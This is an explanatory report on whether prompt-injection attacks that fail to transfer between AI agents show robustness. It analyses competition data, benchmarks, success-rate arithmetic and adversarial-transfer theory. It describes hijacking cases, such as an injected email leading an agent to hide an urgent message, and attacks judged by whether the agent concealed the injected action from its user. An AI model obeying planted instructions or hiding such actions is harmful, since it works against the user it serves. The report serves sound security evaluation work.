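# Does the failure of hijacking attacks to transfer between AI models show robustness?

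## Agent hijacking, transfer and robustness: the terms and the question

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or book a flight. Agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, is an attack that makes an agent pursue the attacker's goal through instructions hidden in the data it reads. The attacker only needs to plant this text, called the injection, in an email, web page, file or tool output that the agent will read while working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hijacking from jailbreaking by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's developer, whereas in a hijacking a third party works against the user.

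Researchers often develop injections on models that anyone can download and then try the same text on commercial models, where much of it fails. Such a failure may mean that the commercial model resists hijacking, or only that it differs from the model the injection was developed on.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A developer sets up an agent by writing a system message that gives the model its role and lists the tools it may use. The user adds a task. The agent then runs in a loop, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes as reasoning, action and observation. In each round, the model writes out what to do next, names a tool and fills in its arguments, and receives the tool's output, which feeds into the next round. The loop ends when the task is complete or a stopping rule applies.

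In each round, the software joins the system message, the user's request and all the tool outputs so far into one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. Special markers show where one party's text ends and another's begins, and Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing else distinguishes the parts. The model has no separate channel for text it should obey, and it processes an email fetched by a tool through the same mechanism as the developer's rules.

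SQL injection, a flaw in older software, looks similar to agent hijacking. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for plain data, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this permanently by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers can make hijacking harder by training a model to give less weight to commands in tool outputs, or by labelling that material as data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever make it impossible. Testers therefore have to measure a model's resistance by attacking it and counting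 how often the attacks succeed, because they can't infer it from the model's design.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example from a public competition. A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. One message looks like marketing but has an injection in its body. After reading it, the agent marks another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The agent's tools allowed every step, and users often ask for mail to be marked as read, so the only thing wrong was that the instruction came from an email instead of the user.

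### Source, target and transfer

An open-weight model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, is one whose parameters anyone can download. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or one of Anthropic's Claude models, is available to outsiders only through its developer's service. Someone with the parameters can run the model privately as often as their hardware allows and can compute how a change in the text would change the output, whereas an outsider using a closed model can only send inputs and see the outputs. Open-weight models are therefore more convenient for finding attacks, even for someone mainly interested in a closed model.

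An attacker finds or optimizes an attack on a source model, then tries it on a target model. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target with its text unchanged. In a direct attack, the attacker develops the injection using feedback from the target itself, for instance by sending a draft, watching what the agent does and rewriting. An adaptive attack is a direct attack in which the attacker also adjusts the method to the defence in place.

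A static attack set is a fixed collection of injections that testers run unchanged on every model. Such sets are easy to run and repeat, which is probably why they are popular. Nasr and colleagues observe that the injections in them worked against some earlier model when they were published. Running an old set on a new model therefore in effect tests whether old attacks transfer.

Language models' output usually involves some chance, so an injection that worked once can fail when it is repeated against the same model. The rerun rate is the share of once successful attacks that succeed again on their own source model. If it is well below 100%, some of the attacks that failed on a target would also have failed if rerun on the source, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without a rerun rate.

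### What a success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack reaches its goal. The rate depends on what counts as a case. Suppose a tester has ten scenarios, each pairing one user task with one attacker's goal, and tries each scenario ten times on each of two models, for 100 attempts per model. Five attempts succeed on each model, all in the same scenario on model A but in five different scenarios on model B. The rate per attempt is 5% for both models, but the share of scenarios with at least one success is 10% for A and 50% for B.

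Such gaps occur in practice. Hofer and colleagues attacked an agent running on GPT-5 with two versions of an automated search. One wrote an injection for each scenario, and the other wrote reusable text to fit many scenarios. Their success rates across all runs were nearly the same, at 4.5% and 4.7%, but the tailored version hijacked the agent at least once in about 14% of the 80 scenarios, while the reusable version did so in 30%.

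The choice of unit also changes how far apart two models look. In the competition data of Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, against 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. But attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, a less than threefold difference. The rates also depend on whether an "attempt" means a chat or a submission. Participants held 271,588 chats with the models, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict and succeeded in 8,648. The overall success rate is therefore 12.8% per submission or 3.2% per chat, and the published rates are per chat.

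A rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises quickly with $k$. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) therefore reports the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds within the first $k$ attempts, and states $k$.

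However, the formula is unreliable when applied to an average success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent against attacks with five different goals. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per goal and 80% with 25. If each attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. But attacks succeeded far more often than average for some goals and far less often for others, so the benefit of repetition varied. Repeating an attack helps a lot when it sometimes works, but hardly at all when it almost never does.

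### Robustness as a worst case

A success rate always belongs to a particular attack. Robustness is meant to be a property of the model, and the standard way to get from the one to the other comes from research on image classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without it, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Given a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a limit $\epsilon$ on how far the attacker may alter the image, one common measure is the expected worst-case loss

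$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between the altered image $x'$ and the original, and $L$ is large when the classifier is wrong. For each image the attacker gets the most damaging permitted change, and only then does one average over images.

The same construction carries over to agents with one adjustment. An injection has no original to stay close to; the attacker may write anything at all in the space available. What limits the attacker is access to the model and a budget of queries, computation, money and time. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of injections that an attacker with a stated access level and budget can find, and let $s_i(a)$ be the probability that injection $a$ hijacks the model in scenario $i$. The vulnerability of the model over $N$ scenarios is then

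$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s_i(a).$$

$V$ is the highest success rate of any attack that can be found with that access and budget. A model is robust at that access level and budget if $V$ is low. No current model would qualify if $V$ had to be zero. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once.

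Now take a static attack set $S$. Its strings are available to anyone who has the list, so they belong to $\mathcal{A}$, and a maximum over part of a set can never exceed the maximum over the whole:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in S} s_i(a)\;\le\;V.$$

The success rate of a fixed list of attacks is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. If the list hijacks the model in 40% of scenarios, the model is at least that vulnerable. If no attack on the list works, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the equivalent point that resistance measured in a test is an upper bound on true robustness, since the search may have missed attacks that work.

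CAISI's tests show how loose the bound can be. CAISI ran known attacks against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted them much better than its predecessor had. The strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model, using some of the user tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

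A direct attack also gives only a lower bound on $V$, though usually a better one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique. The broader search could have used that technique too, but did worse because it did not explore it thoroughly enough. Sometimes an optimizer does worse even than the crude attacks it started from. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents an automated attack on agents, reports such cases and sensibly concludes that a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked better, so the success rate such an attacker could achieve on each target is at least the highest found by any method.

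Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because showing it requires a credible case that no successful attack exists within the limits, whereas a single attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. Nobody can try every attack, so the credibility of that case depends on the quality of the attempts.

There is some disagreement over whether the budget belongs in the definition. Nasr and colleagues want the strongest possible attacker, with computing power "not artificially restricted", and would not give much credit to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day. A defender might reply that most attackers will not use a day of cluster time on one inbox. The definition fits both positions if the budget is stated, since Nasr and colleagues' position is the case in which $\mathcal{A}$ is very large. Neither side can assess a claim of robustness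 that omits the budget.

### Three claims

When an injection from one model fails on another, people may conclude any of the following.

1. These strings fail on this model today.
2. This model costs more to hijack than that one.
3. This model is robust.

Claim 1 reports an observation. Its only real difficulties are that the same string might work on a second try and that a developer can replace a closed model with a new version. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents against injections, makes this kind of claim and limits its assertions to static attacks.

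Claim 2 is a comparison, so testing it requires an attacker who applies equal effort and skill against both models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested a new model with an automated attacker on 85 recorded agent sessions. The report warns that comparisons between models call for caution because this attacker had trained against Claude models. A low success rate on a non-Claude model might reflect that model's resistance, or it might reflect the attacker's practice on different models. Claim 2 can also be true of two models that are both easy to hijack.

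Claim 3 is about $V$, and so includes attacks nobody has yet tried. It implies that the strings in any available list will mostly fail, but their failure does not imply claim 3. Carlini and colleagues call defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". Even a failed direct attack may not support claim 3. *RAISED* also ran an optimizing attacker against its models, and for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never had a success to learn from. The paper says that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

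The problem is clearest in the competition mentioned above, whose organizers released 95 injections that had hijacked an open-weight Qwen model but transferred to none of the closed models. Claim 1 is true of those injections by construction. The question is whether their failure to transfer, or any attack's failure to transfer from a source model to a target model, is also evidence for claim 2 or claim 3, and if so, how strong that evidence is and what conditions it depends on.

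## Transfer results from a large agent-hijacking competition

The 95 released injections come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition hosted by Gray Swan, whose results appeared in March 2026. After it closed, the organizers ran a sample of the successful attacks on every model in the competition. Attacks that had succeeded against the strongest model worked on nearly all the others, while attacks that had succeeded against weak models almost never worked on the strongest. Part of that pattern is real, and part follows from simple arithmetic and how the organizers drew the sample.

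### How the Arena worked

The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In some scenarios the agent had tools such as email or smart-home controls, in others it worked on code, and in the rest it operated a computer through its screen. Nine of the models were closed: three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two of Amazon's Nova models. The other four were open-weight: Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, and SecAlign 70B, which was specially trained to resist prompt injections.

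Participants chose a scenario and a model without knowing the model's name. They could see the whole conversation, the action they had to bring about and where their text would be inserted. After each attempt, they saw the agent's response and the judges' scores. Real attackers rarely know this much, so the organizers call the participants' success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, but this holds only for attackers who are no more skilled or patient than the participants.

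To succeed, an attack had to pass two judges. A program first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by calling the right function with the right arguments. A language model then scored the agent's final response on criteria such as whether it hid the injection from the user. An attack therefore failed if the agent carried out the attacker's action but told the user about it.

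This rule widens the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and its response also passed the second judge in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's response passed in only 24% of the chats where it took the harmful action. Since its overall rate was 0.5%, it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of chats. Counting actions alone shrinks the gap from seventeenfold to about eightfold.

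The organizers also asked companies to switch off any filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, and they disabled reasoning before the answer for most models. A product with its filters on might therefore resist hijacking better than the model tested, and enabling reasoning might make a model more or less resistant.

The other two Claude models had the lowest attack success rates after Opus 4.5, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. The organizers argue that this uneven effort does not explain the ranking, because the order of the models stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated and the models with high rates had not attracted more participants than the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed the competition and commented on its design, so a replication without its involvement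 would be useful.

### Running the attacks on other models

To test transfer, the organizers removed duplicate attacks and sampled up to nine successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks once on each of the 13 models, and also on Gemini 3 Pro and on Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models that cannot process images got only the 2,449 attacks that did not need images.

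Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, 0% worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on each of the more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken models of middling strength fell in between. Those that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other target except Opus 4.5, where the rate was 1% to 5%. Only attacks that had broken Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time.

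CAISI, which helped with the analysis, wrote that attacks on more robust models tended to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that "if an attacker cracks the most robust model, they likely crack everything."

These results don't support a contrast between open-weight and closed models. Across the whole set of attacks, 51% worked on Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed, while only 30% worked on the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. The more vulnerable models on which Qwen's attacks did well also include the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest direct attack success rate of any model. The sample contained 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL. If the 95 released injections are all of those that failed on every closed model, the other 181, about two thirds, worked on at least one.

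Dziemian explains that the organizers chose to release these 95 attacks because they had failed on closed models, which made them safe to publish. That judgment depends on how much such a failure proves. All 95 failed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, even though participants had hijacked it in every scenario.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that direct and transferred attacks can rank models differently. Its direct success rate was the highest by a wide margin, yet at least two other models did worse in the transfer test. One likely reason is that participants found it unusually easy to hijack when it operated a computer. They succeeded in 16.2% of those chats, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. An attack set drawn from 13 models will contain relatively few attacks that exploit one model's particular weakness.

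### What a single run can show

The organizers ran each attack once on each model, including the one it had originally broken, so the results also show how often attacks worked again on their source model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% did, a rate the organizers describe as on a par with that of weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

A collection of attacks that each succeeded once will usually include many that were lucky, so a rerun rate near 50% does not mean that each attack works half the time. Suppose participants try 10 injections that each work 90% of the time and 90 injections that each work 10% of the time. Each group produces nine successes on average. If those 18 successful attacks are rerun, about eight from the reliable group and one from the unreliable group will work again, which is a rerun rate of 50%.

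Judging by the rerun rates, attacks on Opus 4.5 may have worked about as often on other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, as they did when repeated on Opus 4.5. The rerun rates also cast some doubt on the 95 released injections. Some might work on a closed model at the second or third try, because an injection that hijacks a model one time in five still has an 80% chance of failing in a single run. Others may be unreliable even on Qwen3 VL, because an attack that succeeded there by luck is more likely than a reliable one to fail on every other model.

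The most striking number in the test is the 0% for Qwen's attacks on Opus 4.5. If each of the 276 attacks had the same independent probability $p$ of working, the chance of seeing no success would be $(1-p)^{276}$. One can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any value of $p$ for which that chance is at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^{276}\ge 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\le 1.1\%.$$

The published percentages are whole numbers, so 0% could mean one success, which would put the limit at about 1.7%. The attacks were also not fully independent, since several targeted the same scenario and some shared much of their wording. If they provided only as much information as 138 independent attacks, the limit for zero successes would be about 2%.

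These limits are low, but participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly and could see its responses also hijacked it in only 0.5% of chats. If Qwen's attacks had worked at that same rate, there would still have been a 25% chance of no successes in 276 runs. The transfer test therefore can't show that attacks taken from Qwen were any worse against Opus 4.5 than the average direct attempt. The direct attackers eventually did much better because they could keep trying and adjusting.

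The opposite result, that attacks on Opus 4.5 transfer widely, also comes from a small sample of 44 attacks. But the 95% confidence interval for its 44% rate is roughly 30% to 59%, well above the range consistent with the Qwen result. The difference between the two directions is much too large to be explained by chance variation in single runs.

### Whose attacks are in the set

Of all 2,679 attacks, 2.5%, or about 67, worked on Opus 4.5. The 2,679 included 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5. At least half of those worked again when rerun, so they account for 22 to 44 of the 67 successes. The remaining 23 to 45 successes came from the 2,635 attacks on other models, a transfer rate of 0.9% to 1.7%.

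Most of the remaining successes on Opus 4.5 may have come from a close relative, Sonnet 4.5. It was the source of 150 attacks, and at least 12% of them, or 18, worked on Opus 4.5. That leaves at most about 27 successes among the 2,485 attacks from the other 11 models, or 1.1%. Excluding a model's own attacks makes little difference for weak models. The rate for Qwen3 VL was 53% with its own attacks included and would be between 48% and 53% without them.

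The set also contains far more attacks on weak models than on strong ones, because participants found more of them. Seven models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models and the four open-weight models) were the source of 1,888 of the 2,679 attacks, or 70%. Opus 4.5 was the source of under 2%. If every source model had counted equally, the overall rate for Opus 4.5 would have been at least about 5%, twice the published figure, mostly because the attacks found against Opus 4.5 itself would have counted for more. An overall transfer rate depends on which models the attacks were found on as well as on the target.

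Another difficulty is that an attack's source model in this set is the one on which the organizers recorded a success, and the participant may have developed the attack on a different model. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they could reuse an idea from one model on another. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Successes against DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 rose sharply around the time participants discovered such widely usable templates.

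Some of the attacks that appeared to transfer from Opus 4.5 to weaker models may therefore have started out on weaker models. A participant whose attack worked on several models would naturally try it on the hardest one too. If it succeeded, it could enter the sample as an attack on Opus 4.5 and then be counted as transferring to models it had already worked on. Removing exact duplicates would not catch a version with a few words changed. The results show that attacks that work on the strongest model usually work on other models, but they give weaker support to the advice to develop attacks on the strongest model.

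### How base rates produce a lopsided matrix

Even without such reuse, transfer rates between two models will be lopsided whenever attacks succeed more often on one than on the other. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks on both models, and 10 work on model A and 50 on model B. If success on one model is independent of success on the other, about 5 attacks will work on both. The transfer rate from A to B is then 5 out of 10, or 50%, while the rate from B to A is 5 out of 50, or 10%. If instead all 10 attacks that work on A also work on B, the rates are 100% and 20%. In both cases, the rate from A to B is five times the reverse rate because B is hijacked five times as often.

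In general, let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of attacks that work on each model, $n_{AB}$ the number that work on both, and $T$ the transfer rate. Then

$$T(A\to B)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A},\qquad T(B\to A)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B},\qquad \frac{T(A\to B)}{T(B\to A)}=\frac{n_B}{n_A}.$$

The overlap $n_{AB}$ cancels out, so the ratio of the two transfer rates reveals nothing about what the models have in common.

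*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests six models on the same 630 combinations of 18 ordinary tasks, set on copies of six popular websites, and 35 injection templates. An attack succeeds when the agent clicks a planted button or link. Nobody adapted the attacks to any of the models. The paper defines transfer as the share of the tasks hijacked on one model that were also hijacked on another, so "source" and "target" here only label the two models being compared.

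By this measure, attacks on GPT-5 transferred to the other models at an average rate of 82.5%, and attacks on DeepSeek-R1 at only 39.1%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks on more robust models transfer better, and that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Of the combinations, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. Those 71 give a transfer rate of 88.8% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 (71 of 80) and 26.0% in the other direction (71 of 273).

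The transfer rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80 out of 273, or 29%, so the observed 26% is close to the maximum. The same arithmetic determines the order of the transfer rates in the table. The counts below follow from the published percentages and add up to the 948 successes that Korgul and colleagues report.

| Model | Combinations hijacked, of 630 | Average transfer from this model to the others | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
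|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 67% |

The average transfer rate falls at each step as the number of hijacked combinations rises. This pattern is hard to attribute to robustness because of Llama 4 Maverick, which completed only 22% of ordinary tasks without an attack and so may have escaped many hijackings because it got little done. It still appears in the table as a better source of transferable attacks than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

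Of the combinations tested, 71 worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 35 expected if success on one were unrelated to success on the other. Korgul and colleagues are therefore right that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break the weaker ones. Some combinations are more effective than others on most models. But the weak transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 is not a separate finding that needs its own explanation.

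In the Arena, unlike in TRAP, each source model had its own attacks, so the formula no longer holds exactly. It would hold approximately if participants had tried the same mix of injections on every model, which gives a baseline for comparing Qwen3 VL and Opus 4.5. The direct success rate for Qwen3 VL was below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, and so at most 17 times the rate for Opus 4.5. At least 44% of the attacks on Opus 4.5 worked on Qwen3 VL, so base rates alone would predict a transfer rate from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 of at least 44% divided by 17, or 2.6%. That is about seven of the 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL, but the actual number was zero or one.

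Base rates therefore explain the direction of the asymmetry in the Arena and much of its size, but the results are still more lopsided than base rates alone would produce. The sampling rule may explain some of the rest. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The organizers took at most nine attacks per scenario, which spread the attacks on Qwen fairly evenly, so perhaps two thirds of them came from scenarios in which nobody had broken Opus 4.5. Participants also probably gave up crude tricks sooner on a model that kept resisting them. The organizers suspect that attacks on strong models carry over because they exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but these rates alone can't confirm that.

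### The 2025 competition and later rounds

Attacks also transferred at high rates in an earlier Gray Swan competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. An attack counted as a success if the agent broke one of its rules, whether or not the agent hid this from the user. Participants could also attack by messaging the agent as its user, so the results combine jailbreaking and hijacking.

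In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. As in the Arena, attacks on robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Gray Swan (2025) published direct success rates ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The highest rate was about 4 times the lowest, compared with 17 times in the Arena, so base rates alone would make the 2025 results less lopsided. Open weights did not determine a model's rank in either contest. In the 2025 results, attacks succeeded less often on Cohere's open-weight Command R (3.72%) than on OpenAI's closed o3-mini (4.23%).

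The 2025 results also contain a probable case of reuse. Attacks on OpenAI's o3 transferred particularly well, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* takes as a sign of the attacks' strength. But o3 joined the contest after participants had spent weeks finding out what worked, and the paper notes that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. It may also have inflated their transfer rates, since attacks that had already worked on other models would transfer back to those models.

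The clearest evidence of transfer comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, so no participant could have prepared for them. The organizers assembled 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including these two, and the attacks succeeded against both. Across the 19 models, a single attempt per scenario made the agent break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

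Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that its models had scored at or near the best possible result on this attack set for several releases, and that it has retired the test. The replacement uses attacks from a later round of the Arena, held in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios. The testers selected 1,130 of that round's successful attacks because they transferred well between models, the opposite of the rule used to select the 95 released injections.

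On this newer set, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some. A later Anthropic document reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better on this test than any of the company's earlier models.

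These are mostly transfer results, although the system card presents them as measurements of robustness. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is not comparable with the others because that model was included in the round that supplied the attacks. This implies that the other models faced only attacks that people had found on different models.

The same system card shows that the ranking of two models can change when the attacks come from another source. Given 15 attempts, attacks from the newer Arena set had a 2.6% chance of succeeding against Claude Mythos 5 and a 5.9% chance against Claude Sonnet 5, so Mythos 5 appears more resistant. Anthropic also tested both models as browser agents against injections by professional red teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, the attacks broke Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 scenarios and Mythos 5 in 71. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards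 on, they broke neither model. The browser tests used different scenarios as well as different attackers, so the attacks alone can't account for the reversal. But anyone who used the Arena results to choose between the two models for browsing without safeguards would have picked Mythos 5, which the red teamers hijacked in more than half of the scenarios.

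## Why an attack works on one model and fails on another

An injection can hijack one model and fail on another for many reasons, only some of which concern how well the second model resists hijacking. Researchers first studied these reasons in image classifiers, years before there were agents to hijack.

### Shared features and nearby boundaries

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and one made for one classifier often fools others too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explain this through decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that a model labels differently. They trained several kinds of model on the same handwritten digits, then moved away from each digit in a chosen direction until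 the label changed. For most pairs of models, the distance from the digit to the boundary was greater than the distance between the two models' boundaries. An attack that goes well past the boundary of the model it was made for will therefore usually cross the other model's boundary too, but an attack that only just crosses the first boundary may not reach the second.

Training a network on adversarial examples, a common defence, moved its boundary too little to prevent this. In the direction of the attack, the average gap between two networks' boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63 when one of them had the defence, but the attacks changed the image by 5 on the same scale. (Other defences only make the gradients useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking, and transferred attacks can get past those too.)

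Two models can have similar decision boundaries even if their gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input increases the model's error most, are very different. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared several classifiers and found that their gradients were almost at right angles to each other, although their boundaries lined up well.

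The boundaries probably line up because the models learn from similar data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier misclassified it, then relabelled the image with the classifier's wrong answer. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a new classifier trained only on these images did well on unaltered ones, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, and an attack that manipulates those patterns will work on both. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in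 Large Language Models*, cite Demontis and colleagues (2019) for two further influences on transfer, the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

Attacks do not always transfer between vulnerable models, so a failed transfer does not by itself show robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested the hypothesis that attacks on one model will work on another if both are accurate but easy to attack. They disproved it with a modified set of digits on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. They concluded that a defence might stop transferred attacks even if the model remained vulnerable to direct ones.

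### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that an attack can fail to transfer even between two networks that behave identically. The proof depends on where the attacker intervenes. An attack may change the input, such as the text or the pixels, or the representation, which is the list of numbers the network computes from the input on the way to its output.

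Let a network turn an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, and let its output be a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Now take any invertible $H\times H$ matrix $Q$ and build a second network with representation $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $\tilde w=Q^{\top}w$. Its output is

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x).$$

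The numbers inside the two networks differ, but their outputs are the same for every input. An attack that replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$ therefore has the same effect on both, whatever $Q$ is.

Suppose the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output becomes

$$\tilde w\cdot\big(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta\big)=f(x)+(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta=f(x)+w\cdot(Q\delta),$$

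so the attack does the same harm to both only if $w\cdot(Q\delta)=w\cdot\delta$. An arbitrary $Q$ will not usually satisfy this condition.

To see how much harm carries over, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a given length, the most harmful $\delta$ on the first network points in the same direction as $w$. The harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is then

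$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. In a space of many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so $R$ is close to zero. It is also as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the opposite way. The average size of the ratio is

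$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For $H=4{,}096$, a common size in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 1.2%. The average falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with $H$. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially. At this size, their bound puts the chance that $R$ exceeds 10% in either direction below three in a billion.

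The two networks compute the same function, so they are equally robust to every possible input. If an attack on one network's representation fails on the other, that failure is not evidence that the other is more robust.

An injection, however, is an input, so if it reliably hijacks one model and reliably fails on another in the same setting, the two models do behave differently. This difference doesn't show which model is weaker overall. Suppose 50 injections hijack only model A and another 50 hijack only model B. None of the 100 transfers, but the models are equally vulnerable to the set.

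Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Experiments are needed to find out what usually happens, because the proof only establishes what is possible.

### Soft prompts and image jailbreaks

The experiments mostly agree with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels transferred well from one classifier to another, but changes to a hidden layer rarely worked on any classifier except the one they were made for. Changes to the first layer did transfer to some extent, perhaps because the representations there had not diverged much.

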